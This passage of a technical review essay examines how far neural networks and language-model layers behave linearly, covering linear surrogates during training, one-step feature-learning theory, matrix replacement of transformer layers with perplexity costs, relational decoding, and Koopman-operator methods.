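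Let F be the network's prediction and L the linear classifier's. The mutual information I(F; Y) is the amount that F reveals about Y, and I(F; Y | L) is the amount it still reveals to someone who already knows L. The share of the network's performance that L explains is

1 − I(F; Y | L)/I(F; Y).

The table gives this share at the step where the network first performed as well as the linear classifier. For comparison, the last column gives the share when L is replaced by an equally informative classifier that makes its errors at random.

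| Task | Accuracy of best linear classifier | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by random-error classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic labels, linear plus sine | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

(These figures follow the paper's appendix. The main text gives 0.80 and 0.31 for the third task instead of the second.)

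The linear classifier explains far more of the performance than chance agreement would, but a fifth to a quarter remains unexplained, so "almost all" in the paper's abstract is a bit strong. The third task also shows that a network can learn very little in its linear phase. With balanced classes and errors, a prediction that is right 58% of the time carries about 0.02 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.53 bits at 90% accuracy. An 18-layer residual network reached over 90% on this task, so it learned nearly everything after the linear phase.

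The measure also differs from fidelity. Suppose the network's outputs match the linear classifier's, except that a random tenth are flipped. The linear classifier then explains all of the network's performance, although the two disagree on 10% of inputs. Nakkiran and colleagues note that the network's decision boundary need not be linear. In one of their examples, the data lie almost on a line, and after a few hundred steps the boundary is highly curved in regions away from the data.

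The amount of information explained by the linear classifier L levels off and stays there, even when training continues until the network fits every training example.

To look for a longer progression, Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the analysis of the residual network with small convolutional networks in place of the linear classifier. Networks with two, four and six layers explained 0.68, 0.72 and 0.72 of the residual network's performance when it first matched theirs. The corresponding figures for random-error classifiers were 0.20, 0.31 and 0.40. The smaller models' contributions levelled off one after another, as expected if SGD learns functions in order of complexity, though the separation was less clear for the four- and six-layer networks. The number of layers is also only a stand-in for complexity, which has no agreed measure here.

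### Fidelity measured through training

Belrose and Rigg used their closed-form surrogates to track how fidelity changed during training. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to classify MNIST digits, using the AdamW optimizer with batches of 64 images, and saved copies at logarithmically spaced steps. For each copy, they fitted a linear and a quadratic surrogate and measured the unexplained variance, 1 − R², on inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the ten digit classes.

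They expected the linear surrogate's R² to start high and then fall, with the quadratic surrogate's following later. The measurements partly agreed:

- During the first few hundred steps, the unexplained variance of both surrogates fell, so the network became simpler.
- Between 500 and 1,000 steps the linear surrogate's unexplained variance began to rise sharply, and it went on rising until about step 4,000. The quadratic surrogate's hardly changed over the same period.
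- At the end of training, the quadratic surrogate still explained more than 95% of the variance.

Belrose and Rigg did not expect the first fall. They suggest that SGD removes noise from the random initial network before making it more complex. This fits the theory of random networks, in which a ReLU layer with random output weights has a substantial nonlinear part. When training adds a linear function, that part becomes a smaller share of the total. Hu and colleagues' networks start with zero output, so they lack this initial nonlinear part.

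The fall disappears when the comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' class probabilities instead of their raw outputs. This may be because an untrained network gives all ten digits similar probabilities, which even a poor surrogate can roughly match. The later rise is the more reliable finding because it appears on both measures.

To obtain the quadratic surrogate, Belrose and Rigg started from the closed-form solution for standard normal inputs and adjusted it by SGD on samples from the Gaussian mixture. The exact calculation for the mixture would need a matrix with about 95 billion entries, because a quadratic function of 784 pixels has 307,720 second-degree terms. They attribute the noise in the quadratic curve to this fitting procedure.

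### Removing the surrogate's directions

Belrose and Rigg altered the test images to check whether the linear surrogate had found the features the network depends on, which a high R² does not show. The surrogate's coefficients form a 784 by 10 matrix with ten singular values, each corresponding to a direction in pixel space. They removed the strongest of these directions from every test image by projection and ran the original network on the result.

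Removing four directions reduced the network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten left it close to chance, even though 774 of the 784 dimensions were intact and people could still read the digits. The surrogates' accuracy fell in step with the network's.

So these directions are causally relevant, in that removing them destroys the network's ability to classify, but their effect on the output need not be linear. Suppose a network computes t + t², where t is the input's component along some direction. The linear surrogate detects this direction through the term t, but removing the direction also removes t². If the network computed only t², the surrogate's slope would be zero on inputs centred at zero, and the test would not detect the direction.

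The network had also never seen images with these directions missing, so some of its errors may come from the images being unusual. Removing ten other directions of similar variance would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such comparison.

MNIST is a favourable case for this method. Belrose and Rigg chose it partly because a Gaussian mixture models it so well that people struggle to tell the mixture's samples from real digits. The experiment can't show whether the same phases occur in deep networks or language models, or whether quadratic surrogates work as well on harder data. The step counts are also specific to this run. The optimizer was still warming up during the first 1,000 steps, so a different schedule would probably move the turning point.

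### How the linear phase ends

The spectrum of the weights helps to explain how a network learns more than a linear function. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) analyses a single gradient step on the hidden weights of a two-layer network. The inputs are standard normal, and the numbers of examples n, input dimensions d and hidden units N grow in proportion.

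The network's output is close to zero at the start, so the step for unit i is proportional to its output weight aᵢ times the average of y·σ′(wᵢ·x)·x over the examples. If one replaces σ′ by its average value c₁, every unit moves along the same direction,

b = average of y·x over the training examples,

by an amount proportional to aᵢ. The differences between units that this ignores have a vanishing spectral norm. The step is therefore almost a rank-one matrix, and a large enough step gives the weight matrix one outlying singular value. For standard normal inputs, b is an estimate of the slope of the best linear fit to the labels, so this outlier carries linear information.

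Ba and colleagues then refitted the output weights by ridge regression on fresh data. If the step size η stays constant as the network's width N grows, the refitted model improves on random features but can't beat the best linear function of the inputs. If η grows as √N, the model can beat that linear function for some targets.

Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, worked out what happens between these two cases. The nonlinear information appears in the feature matrix, which holds the hidden units' outputs with one row per example and one column per unit. After the step, unit i receives its old input plus a shift of

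ηc₁aᵢ(b·x),

whose typical size is η/√N. Expanding σ in powers of this shift gives terms in b·x, (b·x)², (b·x)³ and so on. Each is close to a rank-one matrix, because it multiplies a function of the example by a function of the unit.

For η = n^α, the entries of the degree-k term are of order n^(−k(1/2 − α)), and its singular value is about n times that. The untrained features have a bulk of singular values of order √n. The degree-k term therefore stands out from the bulk when

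α > (k − 1)/(2k).

The linear term produces an outlier singular value for any α above 0, the quadratic term for α above 1/4, and the cubic term for α above 1/3. Moniri and colleagues prove that the network learns no nonlinear part of the target when there is only one outlier, and that it learns the quadratic part when there are two. In a simulation with α = 0.29, two outliers appeared, with singular vectors aligned with b·x and its square.

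With a still larger step, the network can fit more than polynomials. According to *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024), the network can efficiently approximate nonlinear functions of the input's component along the gradient direction.

All these nonlinear features depend on b, the direction found by the linear fit. When the target is a ReLU function of one direction and the labels have no noise, Moniri and colleagues' formula gives a cosine between b and the true direction of 0.65 at n = d and 0.94 at n = 10d. The target |x₁| has no linear part, so b is only noise and a single step learns nothing useful.

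A large step is not the only way out of the linear phase, since the networks in Hu and colleagues' experiments left it with small steps. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, study many small steps from very small initial weights, training one layer at a time. To first order, a weight vector w moves at a rate proportional to

c₀b + c₁Cw, where C = average of y·xxᵀ.

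The first term is the linear drift. The second amplifies the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, which can include directions that the drift misses. For the target x₁x₂, b averages to zero, but C has eigenvalues 1 and −1 in the plane of x₁ and x₂ and 0 elsewhere.

With few examples, sampling noise hides such eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, Dandi and colleagues found that the leading eigenvalues lay inside the noise bulk at 200 training images and separated from it as the number rose to 50,000. These results come from a convolutional version of their simplified training method, which filters by the eigenvectors of C directly, so they describe gradient descent only to the extent that the method approximates it.

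Longer training can proceed through a series of such discoveries. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) describes SGD as moving from one saddle to the next, where a saddle is a point at which the loss is almost flat but not at a minimum. The paper conjectures that training time depends on the target's "leap", roughly the number of new input coordinates the network must discover at once. It proves a version of this for two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs, under technical assumptions. For example, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ has a leap of 1 because each term adds one coordinate to those already found. The product z₁z₂z₃ alone has a leap of 3 and takes much longer to learn in high dimensions.

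## Measurements on pretrained language models: replacing layers with matrices

The most direct test of linearity in a pretrained language model is to replace a layer with a fitted matrix and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The effect ranges from almost none to complete failure, and neighbouring layers of the same model can differ this much.

### Inside a transformer block

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, called its hidden state. A stack of blocks then updates these states in turn. In each block, attention first brings in information from other tokens, in proportions that depend on the states. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), or feed-forward layer, then updates each token's state separately, usually through one hidden layer about four times as wide as the state.

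Both parts add their output to the state instead of replacing it. This is the residual connection. For the MLP in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that several of these studies use,

new state = old state + MLP(rescaled old state),

where the rescaling (layer normalization) brings every state to a standard size. After the last block, another matrix turns the state into a probability for every possible next token.

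Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity is better. Percentage changes in perplexity are easier to compare between models than absolute changes, because a 10% rise always adds 0.095 to the average loss.

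### How the residual connection raises R²

Suppose a block adds an update u to its input x, and u is purely nonlinear, so it has no correlation with x. The best linear surrogate for the block copies x and captures none of u. Its R² is still 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, if the variance of u is 10% of the variance of x, and about 0.99 if it is 1%.

More generally, the unexplained share of the output variance is

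(1 − R² of the update) × (variance of the update / variance of the output).

A block can therefore score close to 1 because its update is linear or because its update is small.

The much-cited *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) compares the hidden states of consecutive layers in models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, and reports a similarity score of 0.99. It centres both sets of states, scales each to a total squared length of 1, and defines the score as 1 minus the smallest squared error any matrix can achieve in mapping one set to the other. The paper calls this a generalized Procrustes similarity, but the scaling cancels out, so the score is R², measured on the same tokens used to fit the matrix.

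An update with 1% of the input's variance and no linear part would produce the same score of 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the updates were small compared with the states. When they subtracted each layer's input from its output and scored only the update, linearity dropped markedly. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026), which applies the score to models that also process images, also defines a version of the score without the residual part.

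The version without the residual part is also more useful for following a model through training. It rose during fine-tuning in all 28 combinations of model and task that Razzhigaev and colleagues tried, by 0.004 to 0.382. They also trained small models with a penalty that aligned the states of consecutive layers more closely. Oddly, this made the layers less linear. It also raised a 650-million-parameter model's average on the SuperGLUE language tests from 43.3 to 46.1. They suggest that the model compensates for the more similar states with more nonlinear processing, but have not tested this.

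Earlier work on BERT, a 2018 Google model, looked at components separately. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) trained linear maps to match the direction of each component's output, and scored them by cosine similarity, which ignores errors in length. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) used R² and found that a linear map left 30% to 60% of the variance of BERT's feed-forward term unexplained.

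### R² for single MLPs

In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) computed the exact least-squares map for every MLP in three small models, excluding the residual connection, and measured R² on held-out tokens. The models included Pythia-160m, from a family built for research, and llama-160m, which has gated units.

| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
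| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

No simple rule about depth fits all three columns. The activation function doesn't explain the differences either, since GPT-2 and Pythia-160m both use GELU and have the same width and number of blocks.

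Replacing an MLP with a matrix can still do harm when the R² is high. Replacing the MLP in block 1 raised perplexity by 1.1 in GPT-2, 63 in Pythia and 19 in llama-160m, roughly in line with the R² values. But the same replacement in llama-160m's block 0 raised perplexity by 76, despite an R² of 0.96.

Whipp also shows that linearity is easy to underestimate. On GPT-2's block 1, a linear layer trained by gradient descent for 3,000 steps reached an R² of only about 0.25, while the exact solution reaches 0.95. Gradient descent needed about 50,000 steps to converge because the largest eigenvalue of the block's input covariance is about 30 million times the smallest.

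To see what the linear map misses, Whipp added 16 product terms to it. They raised R² by less than 0.01 for the median block and by at most 0.13 in any block. Whipp concludes that the remainder is of higher order or spread over many directions. In the second case, the remainder could still contain much quadratic structure, because a general quadratic function of 768 inputs has 295,296 second-degree terms. The quadratic surrogate that explained over 95% of the variance in Belrose and Rigg's digit classifier was not limited to a few product terms.

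### The perplexity cost, layer by layer

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) measured how replacing one MLP at a time with a matrix changes perplexity in six models with 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Balogh fitted each matrix by ridge regression on the MLP's inputs and outputs for 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The penalty on large weights was small, so it mainly affected directions in which the inputs hardly vary. Balogh computed perplexity on other text, with the matrix in place of the MLP.

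| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest replacement | Most expensive replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345M) | 23 of 24 | +1.6% (layer 8) | +12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | all 36 | +0.38% (layer 5) | +3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | +8.6% (layer 5) | +117.9% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | +3.1% (layer 12) | +28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | +7.4% (layer 6) | +31.7% (layer 2) |
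| Pythia-2.8B | all 32 | +1.9% (layer 10) | +513.2% (layer 0) |

The range for GPT-2 Medium omits layer 0, which Balogh calls catastrophic to replace. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 raises perplexity by less than 4%, while replacing layer 0 multiplies it by six. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers whose replacement raises perplexity by less than 4%, but the table contradicts this for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B. The fit for Pythia-2.8B used only about four tokens per input dimension, so more data might reduce some of that model's perplexity increases.

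Balogh attributes the difference between the two families mainly to architecture. In GPT-2, the MLP receives a state that attention has just updated, while in Pythia, attention and the MLP work in parallel on the same state. Whipp calls linearity "learned, not architectural" in the paper's subtitle. I doubt either comparison can settle this, because GPT-2 and Pythia differ in both architecture and training data. A test would have to vary one and keep the other fixed.

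A small drop in prediction quality after replacing an MLP with a matrix is also weaker evidence of linearity than it seems. If an MLP contributes little to the prediction, replacing it with almost anything, or deleting it, does little harm. Balogh doesn't report how much deleting each MLP worsens the predictions, so readers can't tell from the figures which MLPs are nearly linear and which hardly matter.

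### Choosing between the matrix and the MLP

Balogh also tried using the matrix for some tokens and the full MLP for others. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, using the matrix instead of the MLP raises the loss on the median token by 0.003, but it raises the loss on one token in twenty by more than 0.45. Most of the increase in loss therefore comes from a small share of tokens.

The gate that makes the choice is a logistic regression on the MLP's input, with one weight per dimension and a constant. Balogh trained it to separate tokens with δ below the median from the rest. In GPT-2, it sent 25% to 56% of tokens to the matrix, and perplexity rose by less than 1%. At 4 of GPT-2 Medium's 23 tested layers, perplexity fell by up to 0.10%.

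The gate's choice of tokens contributes little to these results. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random token that can do without the MLP above a random one that needs it, was between 0.54 and 0.61, and guessing would give 0.5. If using the matrix for every token makes the model 2% worse, using it for a random 40% of tokens should make it about 0.8% worse. The improvements of 0.10% or less are small enough to be noise.

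A list of tokens with a high average δ in one set of texts is a poor guide to δ in new text. Balogh made such a list to test an early impression that the gate separated function words such as "the" from content words. The list had 221 tokens with a high average at layer 12 in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that were frequent enough to check in other articles, only 31.5% still had a high average, and for 26.8% the matrix now did better than the MLP. The correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.04, and on a fiction dataset, LAMBADA, it was −0.06. Choosing only tokens with high averages lowers these correlations somewhat, so the reversals are stronger evidence that the list is unreliable.

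Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends on context, but the evidence for this is weaker. A gate given only the context did as well as the full gate, but at layer 12 a gate given only the token's own embedding did nearly as well, scoring 0.568 against 0.575 for context and 0.579 for both. None of these inputs predicts the need for nonlinearity well.

### What fine-tuning contributes

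Balogh's paper claims that removing nonlinearity improved GPT-2 Medium, which would mean that some of its MLPs were "actively harmful". The improvement appeared only after Balogh fine-tuned the rest of the model on Wikipedia text, the same kind of text used in the test. The table gives the change in perplexity when matrices replace the MLPs in layers 10 to 13.

| Version of the model | Change from the original |
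|---|---|
| Four matrices, no fine-tuning | +17.9% |
| Four matrices, 2,000 steps of fine-tuning | −10.2% |
| Four matrices, further fine-tuning | −13.5% |
| Original MLPs, ordinary fine-tuning | −14.8% |
| Matrices and MLPs mixed by trained gates | −17.3% |

The model with matrices alone did worse than the one with ordinary fine-tuning. The gated version did better, but it keeps the four MLPs and adds four matrices and 262,000 gate parameters. This gives it more capacity than the original, so its advantage doesn't show that the MLPs were harmful. Training on Wikipedia text also made the models worse at predicting fiction. Perplexity on LAMBADA rose by 19.7% for the gated version and by 38.6% for the matrix-only version after 2,000 steps.

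In an earlier experiment, Balogh replaced the MLPs one by one, with 50 steps of fine-tuning after each replacement, but did not give the original MLPs the same fine-tuning for comparison. Perplexity was 9.3% below the original level after two replacements, back at that level after five and 71.9% above it after twelve. The early gains may come entirely from fine-tuning. Whipp ran that comparison on single layers. In one case, a fine-tuned linear replacement brought perplexity 5.64 below the unmodified model's, but the same fine-tuning of the original layer lowered it by 16.01.

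### Attention layers and whole blocks in Mistral 7B

Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, fitted least-squares maps to the attention layers of Mistral-7B, which has 32 blocks, and used the maps to replace the layers with the lowest estimated error. The table compares this with deleting attention layers, using average scores on eight benchmarks without fine-tuning. The unmodified model scores 70.2. "Removed" refers to DROP, an existing method that deletes layers chosen by its own criterion.

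| Number of layers or blocks | Attention replaced | Attention removed | Whole blocks replaced | Whole blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.1 | 70.0 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| 8 | 70.0 | 69.4 | 59.4 | 56.2 |
| 12 | 68.3 | 66.5 | 49.4 | 37.3 |
| 16 | 58.8 | 52.9 | – | – |

The matrices help more as the number of replacements grows. But the model loses only 0.8 points on average when DROP deletes eight attention layers, so most of its tolerance for eight matrices has little to do with linearity. Each matrix works on one token at a time, so where a replacement is harmless, the model evidently did not depend much on that layer for moving information between tokens. Some losses are larger than the average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question, the score falls from 65.3 to 62.4 with eight matrices and to 33.0 with sixteen.

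Erdogan and colleagues choose layers by their canonical correlations. These are the singular values of the covariance between inputs and outputs, after both have been rescaled to have variance 1 in every direction. If they are ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, and there are at least as many inputs as outputs, then

1 − R² ≤ Σᵢ(1 − ρᵢ²).

With 4,096 dimensions, the bound is very loose. If every ρᵢ² were 0.99, the bound would be about 41, but 1 − R² can't exceed 1 for a least-squares fit. The bound can still be useful for ranking layers.

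*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports R² for fits to whole blocks of Mistral 7B. The fits predict only the update that a block adds, not the residual part.

| Block | R² of the update |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.168 |
| 5 | 0.452 |
| 15 | 0.580 |
| 25 | 0.638 |
| 31 (last) | 0.930 |

Salfati interprets this as early blocks building features nonlinearly and late blocks refining them almost linearly. Part of the trend may have a simpler cause, which is that these matrices also receive only one token's state at a time. In block 0 that state contains nothing about the surrounding text, so no function of it, linear or not, could predict what attention adds from other tokens. Later states already contain some of that context.

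The same method gives an R² of about 0.95 for GPT-2 at every depth, much higher than Whipp's values for the model's MLPs. The two sets of values aren't directly comparable, partly because Salfati measures a whole block's update, which includes attention. Salfati's surrogate can also produce outputs only in the leading directions that hold 95% of the update's variance. This limits R² to roughly 0.95 and leaves out the remaining directions, where the update may be much less linear.

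### Why replacements do not add up

Replacing Mistral's last block with a matrix of rank 773 reduced the block's parameters from 218 million to 6.3 million and added 1.71 to perplexity, about 15% on a baseline of 11.32. The matrix clearly preserves some of the block's useful function, because deleting just the block's MLP added 3.05. When Salfati replaced five blocks in sequence, however, perplexity rose by 151. The increase in average loss was about 19 times that from the single replacement.

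Salfati gives two reasons. The first is that errors accumulate. With εₙ as the error of the matrix in block n, the states follow

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + fₙ(xₙ) + εₙ.

The residual connection carries every earlier error forward, and each new matrix adds its own. The sum of five equal-sized errors has five times the variance of one error if they are uncorrelated, and 25 times if they all point the same way.

The second reason is that replacing a layer changes the inputs to later layers. Each least-squares map is the best one for the states that the original model produces, but it can have the wrong slope on the changed states, as happens with a single ReLU unit when the mean of its input shifts. Over the five replacements, R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60.

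The experiment doesn't show how much each mechanism contributes. Mistral's other blocks may also be less linear than the last one, in which case some of the extra damage would have occurred even if they had been replaced one at a time.

The remaining layers can adapt to some of the shift if training continues. Balogh replaced twelve MLPs at once in GPT-2 Medium, and perplexity rose by 246%. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, the rise had fallen to 72%, although part of that recovery would again be the ordinary benefit of training on Wikipedia.

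### Variance is not importance

Salfati tried to simplify GPT-2 by projecting the hidden states in blocks 3 to 8 onto their leading principal directions, the directions in which the states vary most.

| Directions kept | Share of variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| all 768 | 100% | 47 |

Keeping 95% of the variance ruins the model, and even the last 0.1% matters a great deal.

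For example, suppose a state has two entries, 100a and b, where a and b are independent with variance 1, and later layers use only b. The first entry then accounts for 99.99% of the variance but contains no information that later layers use.

Salfati compared the 128 directions of highest variance after block 15 of Mistral with the 128 that best predict the last block's output. The two sets overlapped by only 4%. Two random sets of 128 directions in a space of 4,096 would overlap by about 3% on the usual measure, so variance seems almost useless for finding the directions that predict the output.

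Salfati's explanation is less convincing than the measurements. Salfati defines importance as variance times sensitivity, and reports that GPT-2 is about equally sensitive to small disturbances in all 768 directions. If so, importance would be concentrated in the same directions as variance, not spread broadly as Salfati infers. Perhaps the effect of a small disturbance is a poor guide to the effect of removing a direction entirely.

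R² has the same weakness, because it weights errors in each output direction equally, whatever their effect on later layers. In GPT-2's block 1, Whipp found an output feature with about 100 times the median variance, so it counts as much towards R² as about a hundred typical features. This may be how a surrogate with an R² of 0.96 can still badly degrade llama-160m. The canonical correlations that Erdogan and colleagues use do not favour high-variance directions, but they also ignore the effect on later layers.

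### Larger models

Balogh's largest model has 2.8 billion parameters and Salfati's has 7.2 billion. Erdogan and colleagues replaced twelve attention layers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which then ran 32% faster and lost less than 1% in accuracy. They also report that fitting the matrices takes 1.75 hours for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 13 hours for one with 405 billion. These times show that the method is feasible at that scale, but they don't measure its accuracy.

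These studies therefore did not measure the degradation from replacing an MLP in models above 2.8 billion parameters, or from replacing whole blocks in models above about 8 billion. Extrapolating from smaller models would be risky. Within the Pythia family, the median degradation from replacing an MLP fell as the models grew, although Balogh sampled only five or six layers in the three smaller ones. But the degradation from replacing layer 0 rose from 16.9% in the smallest model to 513% in the largest.

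### Linear maps for factual relations

A matrix can also stand in for all the computation between a name and a fact about it. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the hidden state at the end of the name in some middle layer, and o the final state from which the model predicts "trumpet". Everything in between is a nonlinear function F, and the surrogate is

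F(s) ≈ βWs + b.

W is the average Jacobian of F over eight example subjects, and b is the average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ, where Jᵢ is the Jacobian for example i. The factor β corrects for W alone underestimating how much the output changes from one subject to another. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, β was 2.25 in one set of tests. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the underestimate to layer normalization, which discards changes in a state's length. An average Jacobian can also differ from the least-squares slope when the inputs aren't Gaussian.

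A surrogate counts as faithful on a new subject if its top-ranked token is the same as the model's. This is a looser standard than R², because the output vector can be much too long or too short and still give the right token. For 48% of the 47 relations, the surrogate was faithful on most subjects. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, no linear method tested was faithful on more than 6% of subjects, even though GPT-J named 69 of the executives correctly.

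They also tested whether they could use the surrogate to change the model's answer. To turn "trumpet" into "guitar", they computed the difference between the two output states, multiplied it by an approximate inverse of W, and added the result to s. The inverse leaves out W's smallest singular values, which would otherwise produce enormous changes. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the surrogate correctly predicted the model's answer. So a linear map can be useful for editing the model's answer even where it approximates the computation poorly.

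In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models with up to 27 billion parameters. On OLMo-3-7B, the surrogate agreed with the model on 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers chose the best of 36 combinations of layer and β using the same subjects they scored.

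Both studies check only the first token of an answer, which can make the task much too easy. When Rohweder and colleagues asked which university a person had attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a surrogate can match that token without identifying any university.

To find out why some relations work better than others, Rohweder and colleagues built a similar map from the neutral prompt "[name] is known for", which doesn't mention the relation. On OLMo-3-7B, the higher this map ranked the model's answers for a relation, the more faithful that relation's own surrogate tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. The researchers suggest that a relation is easy to decode linearly when the subject's state already makes the answer prominent, which the correlation is consistent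 with but doesn't prove. On three of the seven models, a simpler method that decodes the subject's state directly correlated more strongly with faithfulness, though on one of them the difference was tiny.

They also swapped parts between surrogates, testing them on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The capital-city surrogate gave the correct capital for 12 of them. It still gave 12 correct capitals when they replaced its matrix with the one from the largest-city surrogate, but none when they used its constant alone. For these two relations, then, the constant determines the kind of fact, and the matrix supplies information about the country that works for either relation.

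Some later papers measure something other than fidelity. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) defines faithfulness as agreement with the true answer, so a surrogate that reproduces a model's mistake counts as unfaithful. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the answer from the subject's state. The probes could decode relations for which the eight-example method had found no linear map. Their average reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if the correct answer always came first, ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people. Such a probe can find an answer in the state even if the model retrieves it nonlinearly, so the low scores for Jacobian surrogates don't mean the information is missing.

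## Theory and experiment: networks that are linear after a change of coordinates

If a matrix fits a layer badly in the layer's own coordinates, adding coordinates such as squares and products of the existing ones may allow a larger matrix to fit it well. The method comes from the study of dynamical systems, in which a state changes step by step under a fixed rule.

### Following functions instead of states

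Suppose a map F takes a state x to a new state F(x). In 1931 B. O. Koopman proposed following functions of the state instead. The Koopman operator K turns any function g into a new function,

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)),

which gives the value that g will have one step later. K is linear whatever F is, because the next value of 2g + 3h is always twice the next value of g plus three times the next value of h. The difficulty is that the space of functions has infinitely many dimensions, so K is in general an infinite matrix.

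Sometimes a short list of functions is enough. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, discuss a family of maps that includes

x₁ → 0.9x₁, x₂ → 0.5x₂ + 0.31x₁².

The square makes this nonlinear. But if y = x₁² becomes a third coordinate, then

x₁ → 0.9x₁, x₂ → 0.5x₂ + 0.31y, y → 0.81y,

which is a 3 by 3 matrix. For example, the state (2, 1) has y = 4, and the matrix sends it to x₁ = 1.8, x₂ = 1.74 and y = 3.24. Since 3.24 is 1.8², the three coordinates still fit together, and the matrix stays exact for any number of steps. The functions x₁, x₂ and x₁² span what mathematicians call an invariant subspace, meaning that K turns every combination of them into another combination of them.

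The map x → x² has no such list. A list that contains x must also contain its next value, x², and then x⁴, x⁸ and so on, and none of these powers is a linear combination of the others. For positive x, log x on its own evolves linearly, since it doubles at every step, but x is not a linear function of log x, so recovering x takes an exponential.

Brunton and colleagues conclude that a finite list that contains the state and closes is quite rare. Their further claim that none exists for a system with more than one fixed point (a state that F leaves unchanged) is too strong. Every x ≥ 0 is a fixed point of ReLU, but the list x, ReLU(x) closes because both functions have ReLU(x) as their next value.

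### Extended dynamic mode decomposition

When no convenient list closes, one can still look for the matrix that comes closest. Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley (2014), in *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator*, introduced the standard method, extended dynamic mode decomposition. Applied to some layers of a network, it has four steps:

1. Choose a dictionary, which is a finite list ψ of functions of the hidden state. It usually includes the state's own entries, so that one can read the predicted state directly from the result.
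2. Run data through the network, and evaluate every function on the state x before the layers and on the state y after them.
3. Find the matrix P that minimizes the sum of ‖ψ(y) − Pψ(x)‖² over the data. This is linear regression again, with the dictionary functions in place of the inputs.
4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of P.

For the map x → x², with the dictionary 1, x, x² and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the next values of the three functions are 1, x² and x⁴. The first two are in the dictionary, so the fitted matrix predicts the next state, x², perfectly. The dictionary's best approximation to x⁴ is (6/7)x² − 3/35, with an R² of 0.92.

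It does much worse when applied repeatedly. Starting from 0.5, it predicts 0.25 and then 0.129, but the correct second value is 0.0625. Its predictions eventually settle at −0.6, although no square is negative.

### What the eigenvalues mean, and when to drop some

Each eigenvalue μ of P belongs to a combination of dictionary functions that the fitted model multiplies by μ at every step. The combination shrinks if |μ| < 1 and grows if |μ| > 1, and it also oscillates if μ is complex. In the three-coordinate example, the eigenvalues 0.9, 0.81 and 0.5 belong to x₁, x₁² and x₂ − x₁². After 20 steps, these functions have shrunk to 12%, 1.5% and 0.0001% of their starting values, so x₂ is almost exactly x₁².

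Williams and colleagues tie safe truncation to a spectral gap, where a few eigenvalues have absolute values near 1 and the rest are much smaller. The functions belonging to the small eigenvalues soon become negligible. This argument relies on repeated steps, because a function with eigenvalue 0.5 still has half its value after one step.

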